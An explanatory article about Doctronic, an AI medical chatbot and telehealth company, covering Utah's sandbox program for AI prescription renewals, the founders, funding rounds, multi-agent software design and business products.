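# Doctronic: the company behind Utah's AI prescription renewals

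## What is Doctronic, and what does one need to know to follow its story?

Doctronic is a health technology company that offers an AI chatbot for medical questions and video visits with licensed doctors. TechBuzz News (2026) describes it as a New York-based platform built around autonomous AI. The company calls itself "AI-native" because it started with the AI and added human doctors. Users describe a complaint, and the chatbot asks about their symptoms and history and suggests possible causes. They can then pay to see a doctor. Doctronic became widely known on January 6, 2026, when Utah announced that its software would renew prescriptions for residents with chronic conditions under a temporary waiver of state rules. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, no other state had yet approved a program in which AI could lawfully help decide whether to renew a prescription (*Utah and Doctronic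 Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

### How a long-term prescription runs out

When an American doctor prescribes a medicine for a lasting condition such as high blood pressure, the prescription covers a set supply and a set number of refills, which the pharmacy can dispense without going back to the doctor. Once the refills run out or the prescription expires, the pharmacist normally needs a new authorization from a licensed prescriber. This is called a prescription renewal. Utah officials and much of the press also call it a refill, which is a little confusing because only a renewal requires a new medical decision.

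State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). In recent years, Utah has extended prescribing authority beyond doctors to nurse practitioners, physician assistants, psychologists and pharmacists, according to the proposal Doctronic wrote for the state, which is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

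The delay often starts at the pharmacy, when patients ask for a refill without realizing that the prescription has expired. The pharmacist then has to contact the prescriber's office and wait for an answer. If the office wants to see the patient first, the appointment can be days or weeks away, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*. Patients who run out in the meantime miss doses. Doctronic's proposal links the problem to a shortage of doctors: all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least some areas, and rural areas typically have fewer than one provider per 1,000 residents. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), originally an article in JAMA Health Forum, also identifies cost as a barrier.

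Despite the wait, the decision to renew is often quick. Clinicians frequently renew a prescription without any contact with the patient, or after a standard set of questions, and Doctronic built its case for automation on this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reasoned similarly in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). When it considered whether the AI should have access to a patient's full medical file, it used the information that clinicians across the country routinely have when they renew as one point of comparison.

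The harm caused by the wait is harder to measure. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said that non-adherence, meaning that patients do not take medicines as prescribed, causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States and costs $100 billion. (The company's proposal to Utah cites a range of $100 billion to $300 billion.) He attributed about 30% of the problem to friction in getting the prescription, but his examples included patients who cannot afford the medicine. Expired prescriptions therefore account for some unknown part of that 30%, and the totals don't show what faster renewals could save. The commerce department's statement that renewals make up roughly 80% of all medication activity shows that they are common, but not how often they come too late.

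### Telehealth, health information and prescribing

Telehealth is medical care at a distance, by video, phone or written message. The clinician still needs a license. Under Utah law, telehealth providers have duties much like a clinic's, including documenting the patient's history and symptoms, making referrals where needed and keeping medical records that the patient can see. Doctronic's video visits are ordinary telehealth.

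The chatbot's legal limits depend on how its output is used. Suppose a man who takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure medicine, asks the chatbot about a dry cough. It can tell him that cough is a known side effect and suggest that he see a doctor. This is health information, because his treatment stays the same until he or a clinician acts. If he books a video visit, the doctor may use the information the chatbot gathered, but the doctor decides on treatment and writes any prescription.

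Now suppose he has no complaint and only wants another 90 days of lisinopril. In the Utah program, the software checks his identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in his health, and then either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a human doctor. The state's agreement allows Doctronic to use its AI to "authorize the renewal" to a pharmacist, who can then dispense the drug. The law otherwise reserves that authorization for licensed people. The software may not start a new medicine, change a dose, or renew controlled substances, which the law restricts because of their potential for abuse.

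People disagree about whether Utah has in effect licensed an AI to practice medicine. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that the country had crossed a threshold by giving "something that is not human a medical license." Utah's officials reject that description. They write in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* that every renewal carries a licensed physician's name and that no agreement licenses an AI company to practice a regulated profession. Bressman's description fits Phase Two of the program much better than Phase One. In Phase One, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a licensed practitioner must authorize every request, so the AI in effect drafts a decision for a human to approve. In Phase Two, the software may send the renewal straight to the pharmacist. A physician's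 name would still be on it, but the physician's role would be limited to setting the protocol, with the case reviewed only afterwards.

The waiver reaches no further than renewals. Doctronic's general chatbot and its video visits remain under the same law as anyone else's.

### How Utah relaxes a rule for one company

Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, told Fierce Healthcare that a test of this kind "would not be legally possible without the sandbox." A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a product under loosened rules while officials watch the results. Utah created its sandbox in 2024 through S.B. 149, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act. The law also created Boyd's office inside the Department of Commerce and required it to run an "artificial intelligence learning laboratory program" and report to a legislative committee every year.

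The office works through regulatory mitigation agreements, which are contracts that relax named state rules for one company, for a limited time and on conditions. The head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign each agreement. In health care, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing, which oversees professional licenses and can act against people who practice without one.

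Doctronic's waiver is largely a promise not to enforce certain rules. The division agreed not to act against the company over unlicensed practice and some telehealth rules, as long as it keeps to the agreement's terms and uses its AI only for the renewals described there. The rules still apply to everyone else. Only the legislature, or an agency through formal rulemaking, can change them permanently, and the office presents its pilots as a way to gather evidence for that decision. Margaret Busse, who heads the Department of Commerce, told Fortune (2026) that she hoped the trial would show where AI can responsibly handle low-risk interactions in medicine, lower costs and widen access.

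A company that wants such an agreement tells the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy what its product does and which Utah rule stands in the way. The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes the next steps. Staff review the proposal, then bring in outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience. The company may have to revise its proposal. It also supplies a working demonstration, which the office can red-team (deliberately try to make fail), before the two sides settle the terms.

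This is the procedure as the state describes it today, but part of it is newer than the Doctronic agreement. Proposals now also go to a working group that the Utah Medical Licensing Board set up in 2026. The board is separate from the division that co-signs, and it complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the fact (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

Federal law still applies under a state waiver, although the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Patients keep their right to sue. The state does not endorse the product by signing, and either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time.

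Before Doctronic, Utah had made agreements with ElizaChat, a mental health service, and Dentacor, a mobile dental provider. Interest has grown since. In *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical board, the State of Utah asks for help evaluating about 40 new proposals. Arizona and Texas have created AI sandboxes of their own, and in January 2026 Wyoming was preparing one.

### Timeline

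- 2023: Matt Pavelle, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam Oskowitz, a vascular surgeon, founded Doctronic. The company told Utah that it had served users since September of that year.
- January 2025: Doctronic began to offer visits with human clinicians. The date is second-hand, from Entrepreneur Loop's *AI Prescription Automation Startup Doctronic Raises $40M Series B*, which repeats a report by STAT News.
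- July 2025: The company released a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, that compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The results convinced the founders that their system could handle renewals, and they impressed Utah's commerce department, Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported. Diagnosing a new complaint and renewing an old prescription are rather different tasks, however.
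- October 23–24, 2025: Boyd, Pavelle and Mark Steinagel, the director of the licensing division, signed the 12-month agreement.
- December 2025: The renewal service went live in Utah.
- January 6, 2026: The state announced the program to the public.
- March 24, 2026: Doctronic (2026) announced a $40 million Series B investment, its third funding round in less than 12 months. It had closed the previous round, its Series A, less than six months earlier.
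- April 20, 2026: Members of the medical licensing board wrote to the state asking it to halt the program. Perrone places the letter in March, but the letter itself bears the April date.
- April 21, 2026: The state replied to the board. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) puts the number of signatories at 11 of the board's 14 members.
- May 2026: The state published results from the first five months, along with its memorandum on access to medical files.
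- July 31, 2026: Pennic (2026), in *Doctronic Acquires Virtual Pediatric Platform Summer Health to Expand AI Primary Care*, reported that Doctronic had bought Summer Health, an online service that gives parents pediatric advice by text message.
- October 6, 2026: Utah had approved three more health AI pilots, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*.

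Published accounts of when the Utah program began differ by more than two months because they count from different events. The state dates the pilot from October 2025, when the parties signed the agreement. Deseret News and Doctronic give December 2025, when the service started working. Perrone writes of a January launch, which is when the public heard of it. The medical board's letter wrongly dates the agreement itself to January 6, 2026, though the parties had signed it in October.

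Seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in Phase One, with doctors reviewing the AI's work. Doctronic could originally leave that phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state has since changed the rules so that each group of medicines must reach 250 separately and the office must approve the move. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026), published on October 9, covers Doctronic's pilot alongside those of Legion, Nolla and August AI.

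The 12 months ended about two weeks later. Under the agreement, Doctronic could get one extension of up to a year considered if it asked at least 30 days before the end. As of October 24, the office's online FAQ still gave October 2026 as the end of the pilot and described any continuation as the office's decision. It is unclear whether the office has made that decision.

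## Who founded Doctronic, and who has financed it?

Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz founded Doctronic. *Doctronic*, a page from CMS, the federal agency that administers Medicare, listed both men as co-chief executives in August 2026. Venture capital firms and a few individual investors put about $65 million into the company between early 2025 and March 2026.

### A retail technologist and a vascular surgeon

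Pavelle studied computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and has worked in startups since 2000. In *Matt Pavelle*, his profile on the organization-chart site The Org, he counts one unicorn (a private company worth at least $1 billion), two exits (which let investors cash out) and two turnarounds. His biography in *Doctronic*, a write-up of his interview on the podcast BUILDERS, also lists "some crashes."

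The unicorn is Moda Operandi, an online luxury fashion retailer. Pavelle was its founding chief technology officer, according to *Investing in Doctronic* (2025), in which the venture firm Lightspeed explained its first investment. An older profile on The Org lists the same post at Tinker Tailor, WineAccess, Eleven James and Piñata. He also founded Aimee AI, which used computer vision to identify the clothes influencers wore so that their followers could buy them. None of these appears to have been a health company, but his wife is a doctor, and Lightspeed mentions other medical relatives.

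Oskowitz brought the medical training. He earned his medical and doctoral degrees at Tulane University and a master's in public health at Dartmouth College, then trained in general and vascular surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, finishing in 2016. His University of California San Francisco profile, *Adam Oskowitz, MD, PhD*, describes research on stem cells as a treatment for aortic aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in the body's main artery. The recent papers listed there also cover dialysis access and prostate cancer imaging, but not primary care or AI. Many vascular patients take long-term drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol, so his specialty does involve renewals.

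UCSF listed him as an associate professor of surgery in mid-2025, and Lightspeed used that title when it invested that September. By July 2026, UCSF listed him as a staff physician in the same division. The university gives no reason for the change, which may mean only that he cut back his academic work. Lightspeed also credited him with "more than two decades of experience at top medical institutions." He finished medical school in 2009, so that figure must include his years as a student.

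### Why they started

Pavelle has given several accounts of the company's origin. In the BUILDERS interview, he said that after he married, his friends stopped calling him and began calling his wife with medical questions. They worked at Meta, Apple, Google or Microsoft and had excellent insurance, but they couldn't get a medical answer quickly. He said this went on for about a decade before OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022, which gave him the idea of a technical solution. His friends' circumstances were very different from those of the rural patients in Doctronic's later proposal to Utah.

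Doctronic's web page *Smarter Healthcare Starts Here* attributes the idea to Pavelle's own "frustrating personal experience" with delayed diagnoses and long waits. In AlleyWatch's *Doctronic Raises $20M to Make Primary Care Instantly Accessible*, he pointed to the market instead, saying that Americans wait an average of three weeks to see a primary care doctor and turn to Google or WebMD in the meantime. The accounts are compatible, but the one about his friends is the most specific.

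The only account of why Oskowitz co-founded Doctronic is on the company's website. According to that account, he saw colleagues burning out and patients waiting too long, and he thought doctors had too little time and outdated tools. It mentions him "joining forces with Matt" but not how the two men met.

GPT-3.5 did not work as a medical product at first. Pavelle called it "wildly inaccurate at the time," and it could take in only a little text at once. So he and Oskowitz gave the model clinical guidelines written by doctors and required several models to agree before the system answered.

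They released the result in September 2023 without user accounts, and a conversation disappeared when the user closed it. Pavelle bought a few Google ads and posted in Facebook groups for people with chronic conditions. He recalled that about half the groups banned the company for commercial activity, but people in the others began using the product. Within days they were asking for a way to save their conversations, which he took as proof of demand.

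Doctronic must have started by 2023, at least informally, because it had a product on the market that September. Health Tech World's *Doctronic raises US$40m Series B* (2026) dates the launch to 2023, and *Doctronic*, on the jobs site Simplify, gives the same year for the founding. Lightspeed's *Doctronic*, the entry in the firm's list of investments, and Preqin's *Doctronic Inc*, from a company that sells data on private investments, give 2024 instead. Doctronic may have incorporated that year, but neither Lightspeed nor Preqin explains the date.

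### The three rounds

Startups usually raise a seed round to pay for early work, then a Series A and a Series B, which are normally larger. Doctronic had been online for more than a year before it raised its seed round.

Union Square Ventures led the seed round. Its announcement doesn't give an amount or a specific purpose. Health Tech World reports that the firm invested $5 million, while Sacra, a research firm that tracks private companies, gives the same figure for the whole round in *Doctronic*. Pavelle told AlleyWatch that the round took place in February 2025, but Sacra dates it to May.

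On September 15, 2025, the founders told Axios that they had raised a $20 million Series A led by Lightspeed. Pavelle said that Lightspeed had "preempted" the round, meaning that it made an offer before the company went looking for money. Union Square Ventures invested again, and Tusk Ventures, Mantis, Seven Stars and DVC joined. Sacra also names HF0 Residency as an investor. The individual investors included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the technology executive Scott Belsky. Sohail (2025), in *Doctronic Secures $20M to Scale Personalized AI Doctor*, reported that the company wanted the money to expand its services, both directly to consumers and through health systems and payers (insurers and others who pay for care).

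Tusk Ventures' *Doctronic* lists the Series A as $25 million. Lightspeed, AlleyWatch and Axios all report $20 million, so Tusk's figure probably includes the seed round.

On March 24, 2026, Doctronic announced its $40 million Series B. The venture firms Abstract and Lightspeed led the round together, and Union Square Ventures, Seven Stars, Mantis and Tusk invested again. Torys' *Doctronic raises US$40 million in Series B financing* (2026), a law firm notice, also lists Wittington Ventures as an investor. The stated purpose was to expand partnerships with hospital systems, academic institutions, digital health platforms and payers, and to move into pediatrics.

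| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | February or May 2025 | $5 million | Union Square Ventures | $5 million |
| Series A | September 15, 2025 | $20 million | Lightspeed | $25 million |
| Series B | March 24, 2026 | $40 million | Abstract and Lightspeed | $65 million |

The rounds add up to exactly $65 million, whereas Doctronic claims "more than $65 million." This seemingly minor discrepancy may come from rounding in the published amounts or from a small, unannounced early investment.

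The company's statement that the Series B was its "third round in less than 12 months" is harder to support. If the seed round took place in February 2025, as Pavelle said, more than 12 months had passed by March 24, 2026. The statement would be true if the seed round took place in May 2025, the date Sacra gives.

The same press release also says the Series A closed less than six months earlier, but the founders had announced that round six months and nine days before. Tusk's page dates the Series B to February 2026. If that deal closed in February and the company announced it in March, the six-month figure would have been right at closing, and the 12-month claim would have been roughly right, even with a seed round in February 2025. This is a guess, but companies often announce a round some weeks after closing it.

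### What the investors saw in it

Everyone quoted here owns part of Doctronic and gains if its valuation rises. Their statements are still a useful record of what they were betting on, which changed somewhat from one funding round to the next.

Union Square Ventures invested because of the software's design. It argued that "healthcare works when it is personalized," that personal care requires processing a lot of information, and that a group of cooperating AI agents could do this at a tenth of the usual cost. It also expected the product to improve with use, because each conversation would add to a private dataset linking symptoms, diagnoses and outcomes, and the company's doctors would correct the AI's decisions. The firm said Doctronic fit a pattern it looks for, "large markets being transformed by technological and societal pressures."

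The dataset argument seems to conflict with what Pavelle told AlleyWatch a few months later, that "we never train on user data." The two statements give investors interested in the data and users concerned about privacy different impressions of how Doctronic uses conversations. Both can be true if Doctronic uses past conversations to revise its guidelines or check its results, without training the underlying models on them.

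In a September 2025 post, Lightspeed justified its investment in Doctronic by pointing to the shortage of primary care. It argued that patients who couldn't get an appointment were already asking ChatGPT, but that general chatbots lacked medical accuracy and a connection to doctors who could prescribe or order tests. Doctronic offered that connection, and Lightspeed thought it could become "the default digital entry point for healthcare." As evidence, Lightspeed cited Doctronic's own study of 500 visits for accuracy and the company's user numbers for demand. Lightspeed states at the end of the post that it has not independently verified information from third parties. It has also invested in Anthropic, which makes a general chatbot.

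Lightspeed was open about needing the law to change, writing that it was "convinced that regulation and reimbursement will evolve" in favor of AI systems. Reimbursement here means payment by insurers. In its summer newsletter the following year, Lightspeed (2026) described a path from tools for doctors to "tightly bounded tasks such as prescription renewals" and eventually to an "AI doctor." It presented its second investment in Doctronic as a matter of conviction, but still counted regulation and reimbursement among the bottlenecks for clinical AI.

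In Doctronic's Series B announcement, Ramtin Naimi, a partner at Abstract, said that "the Utah program validated their clinical rigor" and that revenue growth had validated demand. The claim about clinical rigor was premature, because Utah had not yet published any results. Abstract may have seen private data, but the public record showed only that the state had agreed to a test.

Naimi's other reason was that Doctronic had "the courage to take responsibility for outcomes" where others only provide information. This is closer to what sets the company apart commercially. A chatbot that can complete a medical task has far fewer rivals than one that only gives health information, at least as long as the law bars most chatbots from completing such tasks. Abstract is the only lead investor in the Series B that had no previously announced stake in the company. Lightspeed was adding to a stake whose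 value the new round would help set.

Pavelle told AlleyWatch that the Series A investors had been persuaded by clinical validation, several sources of revenue, and network effects, meaning that the service becomes more valuable as more people use it. Holding a patient's health records "creates switching costs," he said, since a patient whose history is in one place has a reason to stay. He also advised other founders that validation and compliance in regulated industries "aren't obstacles, they're moats" that keep competitors out.

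### An investor that also works on the law

Tusk Ventures also advises Doctronic on regulation, and features the company in a series of case studies that includes FanDuel, a sports-betting company. In the Doctronic case study, the firm explains that most state laws on medical practice predate AI. These laws allow only licensed people to prescribe, and often require live contact between doctor and patient and an examination first. Doctronic lacked clear legal authorization in most states, which worried both regulators and potential investors.

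Tusk says that it "helped secure" the Utah waiver and then used it as a template elsewhere. It lists campaigns in Texas, Ohio, Arizona, Wyoming, West Virginia, North Carolina and Tennessee, where it coordinates lobbyists, and separate work on the Food and Drug Administration. At the same time, it explained to prospective investors how Doctronic could grow within each state's rules. The firm was also involved in publicity. The media contact on the Series B announcement has a Tusk email address.

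The arrangement ties Doctronic's finances closely to its legal status, although it is not unusual for a company to hire lobbyists or for an investor to help a company it partly owns. A waiver in another state would make Doctronic easier to fund and raise the value of the shares held by the firm seeking the waiver. That financial interest is relevant to Tusk's description of the Utah program as a "proof point."

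Pavelle told AlleyWatch that investors in health AI want proof of accuracy, a workable business model and "regulatory clarity," and that Doctronic had addressed the need for clarity partly by applying to state sandboxes. The interview appeared in October 2025, around the time he and the Utah officials signed their agreement. Lightspeed had therefore first invested before the waiver existed, expecting that something like it would come.

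### Valuation and later funding

Neither Doctronic nor its lead investors appear to have published a valuation for any round. The valuations can't be calculated from the amounts raised because the size of each investor's stake is not public. Sacra has a heading for Doctronic's valuation, but the text under it describes only the money raised.

No later round has been announced, and in September 2026 Simplify still listed three rounds totaling $65 million. Doctronic has spent on expansion since its last round, most visibly by buying the pediatric service Summer Health in July 2026. Neither company disclosed the price or whether Doctronic paid in cash or shares. Oskowitz said at the time that the purchase was "probably the beginning of a cycle" of 12 to 24 months in which Doctronic would grow through acquisitions as well as its own programs.

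## What does Doctronic offer, and how does its software work?

Doctronic's chatbot is free. A video visit with a doctor costs $39 or the patient's insurance copay, and businesses can buy versions of the same service for their members, staff or patients. Pavelle told AlleyWatch that the AI lowers the cost of visits enough to make them profitable, which lets the company offer for free what competitors have to charge for.

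### From the chat to the video visit

A new user has to be at least 18 but doesn't need an account or give a name. The user describes the problem in ordinary words, and the software asks about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and allergies. Doctronic compares this chat to the questions a nurse asks before an appointment. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) reports a median AI session of 8.4 minutes in the 500 urgent-care cases that the company studied. After the chat, the user gets a list of possible diagnoses with probabilities, likely treatments, and a summary to download. If the user has no account, the chat disappears when the browser closes.

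The software writes a SOAP note for the doctor, the standard record of a medical visit, which covers what the patient reports, what an examination finds, the assessment and the plan. Doctronic's assessment lists at least four possible diagnoses. The study's appendix shows several of these notes beside those human clinicians wrote about the same patients.

One of the patients was a 66-year-old nurse who had had a sore throat with a thick white coating for a week. She rated the pain 4 out of 10, and peroxide had not helped. She had no fever, swollen lymph nodes or trouble swallowing. She took the blood pressure medicines valsartan and hydrochlorothiazide and the thyroid hormone levothyroxine. The AI recorded no recent changes in her medicines. It left the examination section empty because it had only her own account.

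The AI ranked thrush, a yeast infection of the mouth, as the top possibility, followed by strep throat, leukoplakia (white patches that occasionally turn cancerous) and lichen planus, an inflammatory condition. It recommended a throat swab and, because diabetes makes yeast infections more likely, a blood glucose test. It suggested the antifungal rinse nystatin if the swab confirmed thrush, penicillin if it showed strep, and ibuprofen for the pain.

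The nurse then had a video visit with a clinician who had received this note beforehand. The clinician's note refers to the AI's for most of the history ("See intake") but adds that the nurse had taken Flagyl, an antibiotic, the week before and could scrape the white patches off. Both facts point to thrush, because antibiotics can let yeast overgrow and leukoplakia does not normally scrape off. The clinician diagnosed thrush and prescribed 14 days of nystatin, without the swab or the glucose test. If the nystatin didn't work, the nurse was to see her primary care doctor.

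The two notes name the same most likely diagnosis and the same drug, but the AI had missed the antibiotic. The clinician's plan also leaves out the ibuprofen. The clinician gave no reason in the note, but a good one is that ibuprofen raises the risk of kidney injury in people who take valsartan with a diuretic such as hydrochlorothiazide, particularly older people. If the nurse had stopped at the free chat, she would have had a sensible first guess and a painkiller suggestion that a pharmacist might well have questioned.

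Users who want a doctor press a button at the end of the chat. They can't see one without using the AI first. The doctor can diagnose, order lab tests, write a note for an employer or school, and send a prescription to the patient's pharmacy, but does not prescribe ADHD medicines or controlled substances. The patient pays for the medicine separately.

The advertised terms vary slightly between pages. Doctronic's *How Your AI Doctor Works* gives the price as $40 and the average wait as 15 minutes, while its *Resource Center* gives $39 and about five minutes. The company guarantees only that the visit will happen within 30 minutes, and offers the next one free if it doesn't. Dissatisfied patients who paid for themselves can get a refund, while insured patients get another visit instead.

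The chat and the visit are legally separate services. Under Doctronic's *Terms of Service*, the chat provides health information and creates no doctor-patient relationship, while a visit creates one with a physician from one of seven affiliated medical practices. Doctronic supplies the technology and administration. Telehealth companies in the United States often use this structure because many states bar ordinary corporations from practicing medicine.

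The terms also bar people from using the chat for emergencies, pregnancy complications, or the management of cancer, neurological disorders, autoimmune diseases and rare diseases. In Illinois and Nevada, the AI may not respond to mental health concerns, although the doctors can. The terms limit all of the company's services to US residents, but its FAQ says people abroad can use the chat in English.

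### The doctors

Oskowitz said in a March 2026 interview that Doctronic employed 50 doctors, according to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Doctronic raises $40M Series B for AI-native care platform* (2026). They cover primary care, urgent care, women's health and mental health in all 50 states and, according to Doctronic's FAQ, Washington, D.C. The company accepts most types of health insurance, including Medicare.

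Fifty doctors is a small number for a service that runs around the clock. If each works 40 hours a week, about 12 are on duty at any moment, so many of them must hold licenses in a lot of states. Oskowitz explained that the AI lets a doctor see 15 or more patients an hour instead of four. The summary also describes the doctors as roughly 10 times more efficient, but going from four patients an hour to 15 is less than a fourfold increase. At $39 each, 15 visits bring in $585 an hour, compared with $156 for four, which explains much of the low price.

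At fifteen patients an hour, a doctor has four minutes for each. That may be plenty for a case like the nurse's, where most of the history is already written down. But it was the clinician who found out about the Flagyl, and a doctor in a hurry has less time to ask such questions.

Doctronic advertises board-certified physicians. The clinicians in its study of visits from March 2025 also included advanced practice providers, a category that covers nurse practitioners. The company may have changed its staffing since then.

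### How the software reaches an answer

Hayat and colleagues, all of whom own shares in Doctronic, describe a system of more than 100 agents. Each agent is a language model with one defined task, and it passes its output to other agents along with the context they need. According to the company's FAQ, one agent gathers the history, another analyzes the findings, and others "debate possible diagnoses and treatments" before the system settles on an answer. Doctronic hasn't published a full list of the agents' roles, and *How Your AI Doctor Works* puts the number of agents in the "hundreds."

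Dividing the work this way gives each model a narrower job and lets engineers test or replace one part without rebuilding the rest. But later steps depend on earlier ones. In the nurse's case, the history recorded no recent change in medicines, so the agents that weighed up the diagnoses could not take the antibiotic into account.

The agents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to draw on the doctors' guidelines, as Pavelle explained on the BUILDERS podcast, summarized in *Doctronic*. The software searches a library for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the text that the model works from. For a sore throat with a white coating, it might retrieve the guidelines on thrush and strep. The company can change its medical advice by editing a guideline, without retraining a model. The method can fail if the search retrieves the wrong guideline or the model misapplies the right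 one. Pavelle spoke of "thousands" of guidelines in October 2025 and has since spoken of tens of thousands.

Doctronic calls the last step "micro-agentic consensus," and its public descriptions fit two different methods, voting and debate. Pavelle has said that several models must agree before the system responds, which sounds like a vote in which each model answers the same question separately and the software keeps the answer they share. Doctronic's website describes a simulated debate in which specialized agents challenge each other's conclusions. The company also compares the process to grand rounds, the meetings where hospital doctors discuss a case. A system could combine voting and debate, but Doctronic has not explained how many agents must agree, how it settles a disagreement, or whether it tells the user about one.

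These details determine how far the agents' consensus can be trusted. Agreement between two doctors is reassuring because they trained separately and tend to make different mistakes. If all of Doctronic's agents run on the same model, they probably share many of its errors and could agree on a wrong answer. Using models from several developers would make agreement more reliable, but the agents could still share some errors because those models learn from much of the same text.

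Doctronic has not said which models it uses now. The study mentions OpenAI's GPT-4 only as the judge that compared the AI's notes with the clinicians'. Doctronic's sales page for health systems, *Turn website visitors into patients with a guided first step*, refers to "custom-trained large language models" but doesn't identify the underlying model or describe the training.

Doctronic's FAQ claims that the company trains its AI "exclusively on peer-reviewed medical sources." That can't be literally true of a product built on GPT-3.5, which was trained on general text. The guidelines written by the company's own doctors aren't peer-reviewed research either. The claim makes more sense as a description of the sources behind those guidelines.

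The FAQ repeats Pavelle's promise never to train on users' data, but the terms of service let Doctronic strip identifying details from what users enter and use the result to "develop, improve, and validate the Services." The sales page for health systems describes software that compares a user's symptoms with "millions of anonymized cases." Doctronic may not count anonymized text as a user's data. Stricter rules apply to the Utah renewals, and federal privacy rules cover records from doctor visits.

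Error handling is the least publicly documented part of Doctronic's software. The company hasn't published how often its agents disagree, when the software declines to suggest a diagnosis, or how it finds and corrects a faulty guideline. The software may end a conversation and direct the user to emergency services when it detects signs of a crisis. In Utah, ordinary code outside the language model also checks each renewal against the existing prescription.

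In its March 2024 terms, Doctronic warned that its software was "frequently incorrect" and barred anyone without a primary care doctor from using it. The company now warns that output may be incomplete or inaccurate, and recommends, but no longer requires, that users have a primary care doctor. The software has very likely improved since 2024, but the change in wording doesn't show by how much.

### Medical records

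Doctronic also collects a patient's medical records from other providers for free. Doctronic's *Let us remember everything about your health so you don’t have to* advertises connections to more than 10,000 health care facilities. According to the company's entry on the CMS website, *Doctronic*, the software gathers the records in one place and points out overdue screenings and vaccines, as well as details that one doctor noted but another never saw. The patient can then ask the AI about any of it.

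The records come through TEFCA, the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement, a nationwide framework for sharing health information. Patients can request their own records, or a Doctronic doctor can retrieve them for treatment. Patients authorize that retrieval when they book a video visit. They can't use Doctronic to send records elsewhere, but notes from their Doctronic visits may reach their other providers through the same network.

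This could fill gaps like the one in the nurse's history. If the provider who prescribed her Flagyl took part in the network and had updated its files, the AI could have found the prescription. But patients must identify themselves to have their records retrieved, so they give up the anonymity that Doctronic advertises for the chat.

### What businesses buy

Doctronic's *Develop a complete AI care layer* lists four products that organizations can use separately or together. The first is a symptom chat for the customer's website that directs people to the right kind of care. The second is a "concierge" that explains insurance coverage and finds doctors in the network. The other two are the AI doctor and virtual primary care with Doctronic's clinicians. The company says most customers can start using their first product within days.

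Doctronic tailors its pitch to each type of buyer. *Reduce unnecessary claims with smarter routing* is for insurers. *Cut avoidable claim costs with a smarter first step* is for third-party administrators, which process health claims for employers who pay their workers' medical costs directly.

| Customer | What Doctronic provides | What the customer hopes to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Health systems | A symptom chat on their website and support after discharge | More patients who stay in their network, fewer readmissions |
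| Insurers | Symptom checks, help with benefits, summaries for care teams | Fewer avoidable claims |
| Employers | Unlimited AI chats and doctor visits for staff | Better access to care, lower costs |
| Claims administrators | Symptom checks under the administrator's own brand | Fewer emergency room visits, savings to show employers |
| Digital health and device companies | Doctronic's AI and care inside their own products | Medical services that they don't have to build |

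Doctronic does not publish its prices for business customers. Oskowitz said in Fierce Healthcare's *AI doctor startup Doctronic acquires Summer Health to move into pediatric care* that health plans, employers and administrators "generally want a specific ROI" (return on investment).

These customers want different things from the same software. An insurer saves money when a member with a sore throat stays home or chooses a video visit, while a hospital group earns money when that person becomes its patient. Doctronic lets each customer help define the "routing rules" that determine where people go. Steering someone to an in-network clinic is fine, but a rule that changed how urgent a symptom appeared would be dangerous. Doctronic has not published what limits, if any, it places on these rules.

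The sales pages offer little evidence of results. They mention a clinic that screened more than 5,000 patients for autoimmune flare-ups with "over 90% triage accuracy," but they don't name the clinic or explain how it measured accuracy. The example also appears to conflict with the terms of service, which bar people from using the chat to manage autoimmune diseases. The testimonials are weak evidence for a prospective customer. They come from individual users rather than hospitals or insurers, and some praise a product called "Docus." The same quotes appear on the medical records page with "Doctronic" in place of "Docus," and the company doesn't explain the difference.

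More is public about the partnership with Simple HealthKit, which sells kits for collecting a sample at home and mailing it to a laboratory. The patient buys the kit and goes to Doctronic once the result is ready. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare in *Doctronic, Simple HealthKit partner to connect at-home screening with AI-powered clinical care* that the AI already has the result when the chat begins, and that a human physician sees every patient afterwards. He plans to compare the physicians' recommendations with the AI's. It is unclear whether the price of the kit covers the visit.

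### Summer Health and the move into pediatrics

On July 29, 2026, Doctronic announced that it had bought Summer Health, a service that let parents text a pediatrician. Summer Health launched in 2022 and had handled more than 100,000 exchanges for tens of thousands of families. Oskowitz said that Doctronic's users had often asked about their children, and that talks about a partnership quickly led to the purchase.

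Families had paid Summer Health $20 a month, according to EMARKETER's *Pediatric healthcare company Summer Health acquires Gen Z-focused Caraway Health*. On its website, the company promised subscribers answers in under 15 minutes at any hour. Founder Ellen DaSilva also posted company news there (e.g., DaSilva, 2025). Summer Health worked with Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and had an arrangement with the insurer Aetna Better Health of Illinois.

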